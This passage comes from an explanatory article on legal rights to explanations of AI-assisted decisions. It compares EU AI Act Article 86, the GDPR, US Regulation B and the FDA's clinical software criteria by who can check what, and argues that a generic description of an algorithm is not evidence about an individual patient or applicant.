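According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people affected by a decision have the right to ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a loan officer who refuses an application on the basis of an AI score. It doesn't cover a patient whose X-ray was read by an AI system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

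The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would usually require facts about the individual, but "main elements" could also be read as allowing broad reasons such as "credit history". According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because it applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right, so the GDPR comes first.

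Article 86 has applied since August, because it is in Chapter IX of the Act and the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in one of the postponed sections. A transitional rule, Article 111, also generally exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. On a plain reading, an organisation that uses an existing credit model could argue that Article 86 does not yet require it to give anyone an explanation. For now, someone refused credit by an automated system has a more secure claim under the GDPR.

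### Who can check what

| Rule | Who checks | What they get | Truth check | Support check | Faithfulness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Doctor | Inputs, facts about the patient, sources, test results for the software | Yes | Yes, with enough time and training | Only if the software applies a rule the doctor can follow |
| Regulation B | Refused applicant | Principal reasons, often without figures | Partly, with the credit report | Barely | No |
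| GDPR after C-203/22 | Person affected, and sometimes an authority or court | Their data, the principles applied, perhaps what would have changed the result | Yes | Partly | Only by an authority or court with access |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Staff who use the system | Instructions, accuracy figures, help with interpretation | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Depends on the detail | Depends on the detail | No |

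Regulation B and the GDPR both require the stated reasons to be the real ones, but neither gives individuals the means to confirm that they are. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since most applicants couldn't test a model even if they had it, but it means the requirement's effectiveness depends on how well authorities enforce it.

The rules also differ in whether anyone must do the checking. The FDA's criterion, Regulation B and the GDPR make checks possible but don't require the doctor or applicant to do them. Lawyers must verify the citations in their filings, whatever their software provides.

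### A document about the algorithm is not evidence about the patient

Much of what these rules require is information about the system. The same document for every patient could largely satisfy the FDA's second and third recommendations and the instructions under Article 13. Such a document can't by itself show which outputs are wrong, and neither can the system's overall accuracy.

The document helps with an individual patient when the doctor combines it with a fact about that patient. If the developers tested the system only on adults, for example, a doctor has reason to distrust its output for a child. The FDA wants the description to cover the data and the test results so that doctors can judge whether they apply to their own patients. But doctors still need the patient facts that the fourth recommendation asks for, and the mammogram program shows that a large training set doesn't make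 up for missing ones.

The Court of Justice took a similar view of credit decisions when it ruled that handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. However, the expert in Vienna wanted the formula as well as CK's own data, because somebody with both could recalculate her score. An auditor can therefore need a formula that is useless to most applicants.
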